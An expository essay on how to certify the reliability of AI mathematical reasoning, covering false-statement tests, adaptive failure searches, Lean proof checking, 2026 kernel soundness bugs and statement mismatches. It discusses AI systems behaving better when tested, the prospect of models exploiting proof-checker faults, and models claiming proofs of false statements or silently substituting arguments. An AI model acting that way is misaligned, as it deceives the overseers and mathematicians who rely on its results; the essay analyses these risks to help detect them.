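Gemini 4 Argon answers more research questions correctly than Claude Opus 5.5 but does far worse on false statements. Its score implies that in at least 40% of its responses, it either claimed to prove the false statement or proved a different one without saying so. No open model scored higher than a model that always declined would.

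OpenAI's models have improved. When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. In the August edition, GPT-6 Astra did not do this in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and admitted in the other 91 that it could not prove the statement. If the 168 responses were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.8% on the failure rate. But the August, September and October editions together have only 163 statements, so the responses must include repeated attempts. If the model made four attempts at each statement, there would be only 42 statements, and the bound would be about 7%.

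A test with only false statements also cannot distinguish good judgment from blanket caution. Adding true statements with the same wording would show the difference.

Users also need to know what share of a model's claimed proofs are of false statements, which this test doesn't measure. Suppose a model claims to prove 20% of false statements and correctly proves 60% of true ones. If 10% of the conjectures a mathematician gives it are false, about 4% of its claimed proofs will be of false statements. If half the conjectures are false, 25% will be.

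### Automated search

People can think of only so many tricks, so researchers have begun to automate the search. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use results from earlier tests to predict which questions a model will get wrong:

1. A statistical model estimates the chance of failure on each question in a large pool, based on its similarity to questions with known results.
2. The program picks questions that are likely to cause failures and differ from those it has already tried.
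3. A language model studies these examples and writes a harder problem of the same kind. In one version, it must also move the problem to a new topic, so that the search does not produce a hundred puzzles about counting apples.
4. The target model answers, and the result improves the next prediction.

On school-level word problems, GPT-5 failed 3.2% of those a language model wrote without guidance, but 15 to 21% of those from the guided search. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 7.3% and 21 to 31%. The guided search needed 3 to 8 problems on average to find Gemini's first failure, while unguided methods needed 17 to 27. These percentages apply to the problems the search chose, so they are not error rates for ordinary users.

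Some of the failures may also be mistakes in the answer key. Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the problems and the answers, and when Huang and colleagues solved 80 of the problems themselves, they found that 8 of its answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash had made the same mistake on 5 of those 8, so the test had counted its wrong answers as right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one. This is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5 may have been right where the key was wrong. If a tenth of the key's answers were wrong, those errors could account for half or more of GPT-5's failures in the guided search.

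*CART* (2026) compares another adaptive search with a fixed set of test cases, mostly on overconfidence and errors that spread from one step to the next. The results differed most where the fixed cases had produced almost no failures. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models were especially sensitive to the search, while Claude was comparatively robust. A nearly perfect score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on slightly different questions.

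### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the system is reliable or because the search is too weak to find them. The result supports a conclusion only about the inputs the search could reach. Even for those inputs, an adaptive search gives no error bound, because it does not draw them at random.

Huang and colleagues' results show that the failure rate a tester finds depends heavily on the search method. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 35.2% of the problems GPT-5 wrote using one version of their guided search, but on only 2.6% of those a smaller model, Gemma 3, wrote without guidance. A tester who used only the weaker method and stopped after 20 problems would have had a 59% chance of finding no failures.

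More attempts don't help if the search cannot produce the kind of input that causes failures. Suppose a program starts from a pair with a single solution and rewords Quadrant's problem without ever changing the numbers. It could run for years without finding any of the 29 million pairs that Quadrant gets wrong. The inputs that cause failures in the Consistent Reasoning Paradox are even harder to reach, because each one contains a copy of the machine's code.

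Testers can measure how well a search finds failures by planting some. They modify a copy of the system so that it fails on 20 secret kinds of question, then count how many the search finds. If it finds 18, then finding no failures in the real system is stronger evidence of reliability than if it finds 2. However, the planted failures may be easier to find than the natural ones.

*Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) proposes reporting the effort needed to expose a failure as a "cost certificate", while noting that this does not establish universal robustness. This figure is useful for comparing two systems under the same search, but someone with a better search may find a failure with far less effort.

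### Four parts of agent reliability

Systems also meet variation that nobody designed to cause trouble. Rabanser and colleagues study this in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They leave out deliberate attacks and divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost.
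- Robustness is the share of its usual accuracy that an agent keeps when a tester rephrases the instructions, rearranges the data or makes tools fail.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, and how little harm results when it does.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs of each task and five rewordings of its instructions. Accuracy rose substantially across releases, but the average of consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the research tasks. Calibration improved noticeably, while consistency barely changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as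 larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded.

Measured consistency stayed flat partly because the formula gives full marks for a task that the agent always fails. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower the score before raising it. The results still support the weaker claim that a buyer cannot infer reliability from accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon's results on false theorems support the same conclusion for a newer model and a different kind of task.

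### Average error or worst error

A certificate that reports only the average error rate can hide a severe weakness on a rare kind of question. If it reports only the worst failure found, the result depends on how thoroughly the tester searched, which gives a developer a reason to search less. It also doesn't show how often users will encounter that failure.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average, because a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent harmless ones. For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score. But their safety score, one minus the violation rate times the average severity, can also hide rare, severe failures. An agent that causes the most serious kind of harm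 in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations, which have a weight of 0.25, in 4% of tasks, and only the breakdown by severity distinguishes them.

A certificate should therefore report average reliability and the worst failures separately. The average needs a random sample and an error bound. The worst failures need a description of the search method, the number of attempts and the kinds of change the search could make. Once a search has revealed a weakness, the tester can treat questions of that kind as a separate population, draw a new random sample from it and give a second bound. For Quadrant, this would mean one bound for all pairs of equations and another for pairs without a single solution. The new sample should exclude the examples that exposed the weakness, because the tester chose them for failing.

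### Systems that behave differently under test

Both figures apply to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way there as it does during a test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. An AI system could also come to behave better during tests, without anyone intending it, if training rewarded care on questions that look like exam questions.

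Suppose a system gets 0.2% of questions that look like a test wrong, and 5% of all others. If 95% of a tester's questions look like a test, the measured error rate will be about 0.44%. If only 5% of users' questions do, users will see an error rate of almost 4.8%. Testing more questions from the same mix would only make the 0.44% estimate more precise. An adversarial search could be even more misleading, because the strange inputs it produces may be the easiest to recognize as tests, so it could find no failures in a system that often fails in use.

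The form of a test can also make a system look worse than it is. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's refusals came in response to questions written up and down the columns of a grid, a format few users would choose.

Developers can cause a similar problem by training on a known kind of test. Dekoninck and colleagues used their own method to make almost 6,000 training questions from older papers. After training on answers to these questions, a small model gained 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv but only 2.8 points on ArXivMath. The BrokenArXiv gain may reflect better judgment about false claims in general, or just familiarity with this kind of question. Testing the model on false claims in another form, such as a mistaken step in a user's own proof, would help show which explanation is right.

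To check for such differences, a tester can split a random set of problems in two, present half as an exam and half as ordinary requests, and compare the error rates. A large gap is strong evidence that the system's behavior depends on the setting. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the system may recognize both halves as a test. A more secure method is to audit a random sample of answers the system has already given to real users. Because the sample is chosen afterward, the system can't have behaved differently for the audited answers, unless it could tell that some kinds of request were more likely to be audited. But real questions come without an answer key, so someone has to work out the right answers afterward.

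## What a machine-checked proof certifies

A proof assistant can check a formal proof without an answer key. This avoids the slow part of auditing real answers, where someone has to work out afterward what the right answers were. The verdict depends only on the proof, not on who wrote it or on whether a model behaves differently under test. The check therefore establishes whether this one proof is valid, not how reliable the reasoner is.

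### A small proof, step by step

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It takes any two statements, p and q, and an assumption h that both are true (the symbol ∧ means "and"). The claim is "q and p". Everything after `:=` is the proof term, an expression that builds a proof of the claim out of h. The kernel checks it as follows:

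1. h is a proof of "p and q", so its second half, h.2, proves q, and its first half, h.1, proves p.
2. The angle brackets join a proof of q and a proof of p, in that order, into a proof of "q and p".
3. This is exactly the claim, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

With h.1 and h.2 the other way round, the term would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it.

Most proof terms are far too long to write by hand, so people and AI systems write commands that call other programs to build them. Those programs can safely contain mistakes, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design, in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof terms, as a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

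A user also needs to know which axioms the proof assumes. The command `#print axioms swap` lists them, and in this case there are none. Much of mathematics relies on Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes two objects equal when a definition puts them in the same class. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, calls all three benign.

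If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a proof and treats the gap as an axiom. Any other name on the list means the theorem depends on an additional assumption.

### Reliable theorems from an unreliable prover

Repeated attempts are risky with an ordinary grader because it sometimes accepts a wrong proof. If a model writes one valid proof in a thousand attempts, it wastes a lot of computing time, but a kernel without faults never accepts an invalid proof, so every theorem it accepts follows from the axioms. If a grader that accepts 98% of right proofs and 5% of wrong ones checked the same attempts, about 98% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

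A real kernel may have faults, and its error rate depends on what the prover is trying to do. An ordinary mistake will hardly ever hit a fault, but a proof designed to exploit one will be accepted every time. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being explicitly asked to. That is reassuring, but training that rewards a model for accepted proofs would reward an exploit just as much. Lean's own guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious rather than honest.

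The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. This is true of anyone who takes the verification on trust. But a reader who doubts the verification can rerun it without understanding the mathematics, whereas checking an expert's opinion of a prose proof requires understanding it.

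### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, recommends asking four questions before "checked in Lean" carries any weight, especially if an AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all of them:

1. "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"
2. "Does the code compile?"
3. "Does the code prove the theorem as stated?"
4. "Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"

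The first is about meaning, and the kernel cannot answer it. The other three are mostly a matter of running the right programs.

Compiling the code for a very long proof can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard would not make any claims about the proof until the code compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, to which Anthropic provided temporary access. Buzzard had also isolated the code from the rest of the computer in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file.

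Lean code can compile even when part of the proof is missing. A theorem can look complete in the editor even though a lemma it relies on contains a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Listing the axioms the theorem depends on reveals the gap. Checking whether the kernel itself is correct calls for a second, independently written kernel.

Buzzard wrote in mid-November that nobody had yet run all these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers, but saw no reason to expect failures.

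Artificial Wasteland, a site written by an AI model, asked the questions about the 26 Lean files behind its own claims. Two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean. In the others, eight theorems now depended on `Classical.choice`, which the site had said they did not use. The proofs had not changed, but the new version of Lean supplied a different proof of a basic fact about whole numbers. The theorems meant the same as before, and every kernel accepted all 26 files after repairs. Still, a claim about which axioms a proof uses should name the version of Lean.

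### The comparator

Lean's guide describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Finds gaps in the theorem's own proof | The authors of every imported file, including their axioms |
| Printed axioms | Finds gaps and extra axioms in everything the proof relies on | The honesty of those authors |
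| lean4checker | Finds theorems that bypassed the kernel | That no author was cunning enough to corrupt the stored files or the computer |
| Comparator | Finds deliberately deceptive proofs | The trusted statement, the sandbox and at least one kernel |

The guide recommends the comparator whenever a proof may be malicious, which by its own definition includes any unreviewed proof by AI. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains how the tool works:

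1. The user writes a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. The prover submits a "solution" file, which contains the same theorem with a proof.
3. The comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results in a simple format.
4. It checks that the two statements match, including every definition they depend on. A prover therefore can't win by redefining a symbol.
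5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the user has permitted, then runs the exported proof through one or more kernels.

The order matters. If the user has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, malicious code in it could have altered the challenge.

The comparator is less useful when the challenge leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks the prover to supply a statement X and prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when X does. The user expects X to be "true" or "false", but the prover can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Reservoir's documentation says that such tasks always need a further check, possibly by a person.

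### What went wrong in 2026

In 2026, AI models became very good at finding faults in proof checkers. A fault that lets a checker accept a contradiction lets it accept any statement. One AI-assisted search found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, another proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. This was weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sound, since other searches that year found faults in it.

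Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a repair on 22 July. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), a malicious program could use the fault to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to do this. The fault did not affect anyone who used the comparator.

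On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. nanoda checked that part, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated fault in another check. In the part that Lean's kernel skipped, the disproof had an expression that this version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

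On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. Bailey's kernel had received its own fix a week before the report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

The Collatz fault let a malicious program prove anything, despite several of the usual precautions. Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) demonstrates a proof of 0 = 1 for which Lean listed no axioms. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the fault could be exploited even through the comparator. Brossard therefore advises anyone who uses Lean proofs as evidence for safety-critical products to recheck them with a repaired kernel.

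But the fault did not cast doubt on ordinary Lean proofs. Someone could exploit it only by writing a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks what the kernel skipped. De Moura also stresses that the fault was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more faults with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the August release, lists five repaired faults that could make the kernel accept a falsehood, including Hulin's and the Collatz fault, and a sixth that might. The Collatz fault and one other of the five affected people who used the comparator with only the official kernel.

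A later case shows why the list of axioms matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a false proof that gets the usual check marks in Lean's editor. Lean allows a proof to run a calculation as compiled code and take the result as an axiom, which is faster but requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. For one operation on text, the compiled code gave a different result from the definition in Lean's logic, which produced a contradiction without any fault in the kernel. The extra axiom appeared in the printed list, so anyone who checked the list would have been warned. Developers merged a partial repair about three hours after the report and completed it within five days.

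### Several kernels or a smaller one

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking proofs with independent kernels still works, because the disproof needed two different faults in two programs. Lean has relied on this approach more since October. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a single command that now checks a project with the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

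A second kernel helps, but as with separately written programs, multiplying the two failure rates does not reliably give the chance that both fail. A prover who knows a fault in each kernel can exploit both in one proof, as the Collatz disproof did. With several kernels, such a proof passes every kernel only while each has an unrepaired fault.

The kernels are also not fully independent. lean4lean follows the official kernel closely and had the Collatz fault too. con-ron is a translation of con-leche, so the five programs represent at most three designs.

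Lawrence Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, is much more skeptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he writes that storing whole proofs so that a second program can check them is like towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

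Paulson published this on 30 July. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the faults found in the search with OpenAI. None of these faults came from a theorem that someone had relied on, but they show that a second kernel can catch what the first misses.

Paulson's other argument is harder to answer. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, including the kind behind the Collatz fault. Proof assistants such as HOL Light and HOL4 derive these definitions outside the kernel from a few basic rules, so a mistake in deriving them cannot produce a contradiction. For anyone whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends those systems or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof that it works correctly.

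But a mathematician who switches to another system can't simply cite the theorems in Lean's mathematical library, which contains nearly 300,000 of them, according to Hales. Lean's developers are also simplifying the official kernel, which should reduce the number of places where faults can occur.

They have also adopted the idea of a verified kernel. con-leche comes with a proof that the theorems it accepts can never contradict each other, provided a certain version of set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

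The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. This apparent circularity would matter only if the official kernel had a fault and con-leche's proof happened to depend on it. A mistake in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program is a more realistic risk. con-ron reduces this risk by using a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same mistake.

De Moura writes that the present method of running additional kernels does not scale to projects such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or to another project that exceeds 50 million lines. The strictest checks are therefore least practical for very long proofs, which are also the hardest for people to read.

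Using more kernels would not help if Lean's logic were inconsistent, because they all implement the same logic. Hales's assessment of Lean addresses this concern with a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed that ZFC set theory can be translated into the kind of logic Lean uses, and that a version of this logic can be translated back into ZFC plus axioms asserting that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations.

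*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. A mathematician who trusts that set theory therefore has no further reason to doubt what Lean's logic can prove about such statements. The result does not cover programming mistakes like those of 2026.

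### When the search finds no proof

An accepted proof is strong evidence that an answer is correct, but a failed search for a proof is often very weak evidence that it is wrong. The search may fail because the answer is wrong, but also because the Lean translation is faulty, the library lacks a fact the proof needs, or the program ran out of time. To show that a statement is false, a system has to prove its negation.

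Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, and a prover finds proofs for 30% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer without a proof is right is

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

How far a failed search lowers the chance that an answer is right depends on the share of right answers the prover can prove. Here, the failure lowered the chance only from 90% to 86%. If the prover could find proofs for 99% of right answers, a failure would lower it to about 8%.

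*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A model solved each problem many times, and the team grouped the solutions by their final answer. Another model translated each answer into a Lean statement, and a prover tried to prove it.

With a small translation model, only 28% of the problems had at least one answer with a proof, but the model's most common answer was right on about 91% of all the problems. So on at least 63% of the problems, the most common answer was right and no answer had a proof. Anyone who treated a missing proof as a sign of error would have rejected a right answer on at least seven out of eight of the problems without a proof.

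Failed searches also make the successful ones harder to interpret. Bourigault and colleagues measured the share of a model's solutions whose answer had a proof. The leading proved answer was right 96% of the time when this share was high, but only 20% of the time when it was low. Suppose 25 of 32 solutions give the answer 1/2, which the prover does not prove, and three give 3/4, which it does. The proof is then a poor reason to prefer 3/4.

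Their remedy is to accept a proved answer only if proofs cover enough of the model's solutions and the answer is well ahead of the most common unproved one, and otherwise to abstain. They choose the cutoffs using problems with known answers, which gives an error bound for the accepted answers. With the small translation model, the strictest version certified nothing in 20 random splits of the data. A better translation model raised coverage to 79%, and the procedure then succeeded in 17 of the 20 splits. It accepted answers to about 48% of the problems, and 98% of those answers were right.

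The team read the small model's proofs and found that only about 43% were faithful to the original problem. Most of the others proved something true but irrelevant, or merely that a quantity equals itself. A faulty kernel did not cause the wrong answers that had proofs.

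## Whether the checked statement is the one that was claimed

No kernel can answer the first of Buzzard's four questions, whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Buzzard's example on Xena is an attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. With different letters, it is:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This statement is false, though it looks right and compiles. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring x, y and z to be positive fixes it.

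This mistake is fairly harmless, because every attempt at a proof would fail and people would wonder why. A mistake that leaves the statement true is more dangerous. Suppose the translator adds the assumption that n is a multiple of 4. The result is a theorem that Fermat could prove, and the kernel will accept the proof. Anyone who hears only that "Fermat's Last Theorem" has a checked proof will believe that Lean has confirmed a much harder result.

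A reader of a paper with Lean code therefore has to ask whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the formal proof follows the written argument, and whether the Lean proof is still worth having if only the statements match.

### How often the statements differ

By Buzzard's count, OpenAI's October release has 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also does not state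 the paper's main theorem.

Published totals for the Lean code differ, apparently because people counted different things. Buzzard counted 290 theorems, and Signal Desk counted 300 main results. Buzzard also gives a figure of 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, with at least some Lean code. DeMillo and Lipton give 162 machine-verified papers, but this may be a count of problems, since 162 is 44% of OpenAI's 372 problems. The mismatch rate is 12 or 13% with any of the three larger totals. It would be 23% with 162, but the 38 mismatches came from Buzzard's 290 theorems.

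An auditor should count those 38 mismatches as results without a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the release had a complete Lean certificate. If that figure includes the mismatches, the share with a Lean proof of the main theorem is closer to 37%.

The comparator does not catch this kind of mismatch, because OpenAI supplied the challenge files as well as the proofs. One challenge file contains the corollary from the Lech paper, so a proof of the corollary can pass every check.

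Checking the printed list of axioms can also miss a mismatch. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation, reports that errors in matching statements are the most common problem its developers have found. For example, a theorem may assume something that it was supposed to prove. An assumption written into a theorem is not an axiom, so it doesn't appear in the list.

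In spring 2026 Meta announced the results of a much larger project, in which its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) recounts how Lean users soon disputed the claim. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error. In algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Meta had relied mostly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

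Newer systems seem to do better. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes one that translated 20 papers on mathematical optimization, and experts judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful to the source. That is still about one mismatch per paper. If the mismatches were spread randomly, about a third of the papers would have none. One wrong definition can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

AI models can help find mismatches, but they are not accurate enough to replace people. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), a language model compared statements in papers with a short list of candidates in Lean and was right on about 92% of 98 items. Repeated runs agreed on 96 or 97 of the 98, so asking again would expose few of its mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) requires two models from different companies to agree that a translation is faithful,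 but this still misses the mistakes that both models make.

### Statements that people can check

Checking a statement by eye is easy if it is short and uses trusted definitions. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the theorem's Lean statement is only nine lines. It uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves "little room for rigging". Buzzard considers Mathlib trustworthy because human experts check it carefully. According to Hales, it has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors.

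Many theorems need definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library.

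Buzzard writes that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem is that the list is complete. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true.

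Software can also reduce how much people have to read. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that shows each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the assumption in the paper it represents, and marks any assumptions the paper leaves unstated. In one case the Lean code ran to about 26,000 lines, but the author could confirm the statements without reading any of the proofs. EconCSLib has a similar display. It also uses a model that hasn't seen the paper to translate the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, so the model can't copy the original wording.

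For very long proofs, the statement may deserve a separate audit. *ProofVMM* (2026) cites an audit of the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that included a review of the statement and an independent kernel check.

### HumanLean

Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich has built a system called HumanLean to make formal proofs easier to compare with papers. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that the group first audited existing work and found inconsistencies in publications from OpenAI and Axiom Math and among 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the code and the paper used different methods. Cole does not report how many proofs passed, so the audit gives no mismatch rate.

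The group also formalized nine papers on various topics, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging but weak evidence. With no mismatches in nine papers, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28%,

and even this assumes that the nine papers were a random sample and that the reviewers missed nothing. A system with the 13% mismatch rate of OpenAI's release would have more than one chance in four of passing the same test.

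HumanLean makes its proofs more readable partly by adding assumptions and results cited from other papers. If a proof takes a cited result as an assumption, Lean does not check that result, so somebody must confirm that the cited paper contains it. In First Proof's second round, for example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that does not exist. A formal proof that assumed this theorem would have compiled.

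Vechev told Cole that there are not enough human experts to check all this material, which is also very hard to read because people didn't write it.

### Right theorem, different argument

Even when the statements match, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Lean's acceptance therefore shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

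They attribute the problem to how such systems work. A model revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, but the kernel does not compare the proof with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can get a proof accepted only by using a different argument.

An accepted Lean proof is therefore modest evidence for the prose. Suppose 90% of written proofs are right, and a model finds Lean proofs for 80% of the theorems with right written proofs and 50% of those with wrong ones. Among theorems with a Lean proof, the share with a right written proof is

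(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 94%,

only slightly more than before.

The main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the paper concerns an operation that undoes a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of the original function. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so its bound is weaker than the one the paper claims.

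The paper's step is valid despite this difference. Both versions add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers. In the paper, the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the pair's size, and in Lean they shrink like the inverse fourth power. For pairs, any power above 2 gives a finite total, which covers both cases. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate that is still enough for the final theorem.

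Elsewhere, the two proofs bound a term involving pressure by quite different methods, and the resulting bounds are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is incorrect. But they object to treating the code as a check of the written proof, which they think needs the same peer review as any other.

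### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis, who also worked on the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, proves with Circelli and Hansen that a faithful translator faces a task "harder than any computational problem". The proof uses an imaginary textbook:

1. The author writes an equation that contains a number n and at least nine unknowns, with whole-number coefficients. N is defined as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers.
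2. The author sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
3. The remark is trivially true of any number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist, and neither does r.
4. In that case a faithful translator has to refuse, because the passage is not about any number. The translator must therefore decide whether N exists.

This decision is harder than the halting problem. For any computer program, there is an equation of this kind that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even a machine that could decide whether any program stops on a given input could not always decide whether N exists, because it would have infinitely many inputs to check.

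Bastounis and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the number of limits needed to solve it. The halting problem needs one. A computer can run the program for longer and longer, answering "it never stops" until the program stops, then changing its answer. The answers eventually settle on the truth, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Deciding whether N exists takes two limits, and more complicated definitions take three, four or any larger number. No fixed number of limits is enough for a translator that has to handle all of these definitions. Bastounis and colleagues use "any computational problem" to mean any problem that a fixed number of limits can solve.

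The theorem applies only to a translator that must handle every text of this kind and always respond with either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy translator will often have to give that answer.

The most doubtful requirement is that the translator must decide whether N exists. The translator could instead write "there is a smallest such n, and for r = 1/(n + 1) the identity holds" without knowing whether n exists. If n does not exist, the sentence is false and no proof of it will compile. The difficulty is then in proving the statement, not in translating it. The theorem is mathematically correct, but it does not show that people or AI systems cannot translate ordinary theorems faithfully.

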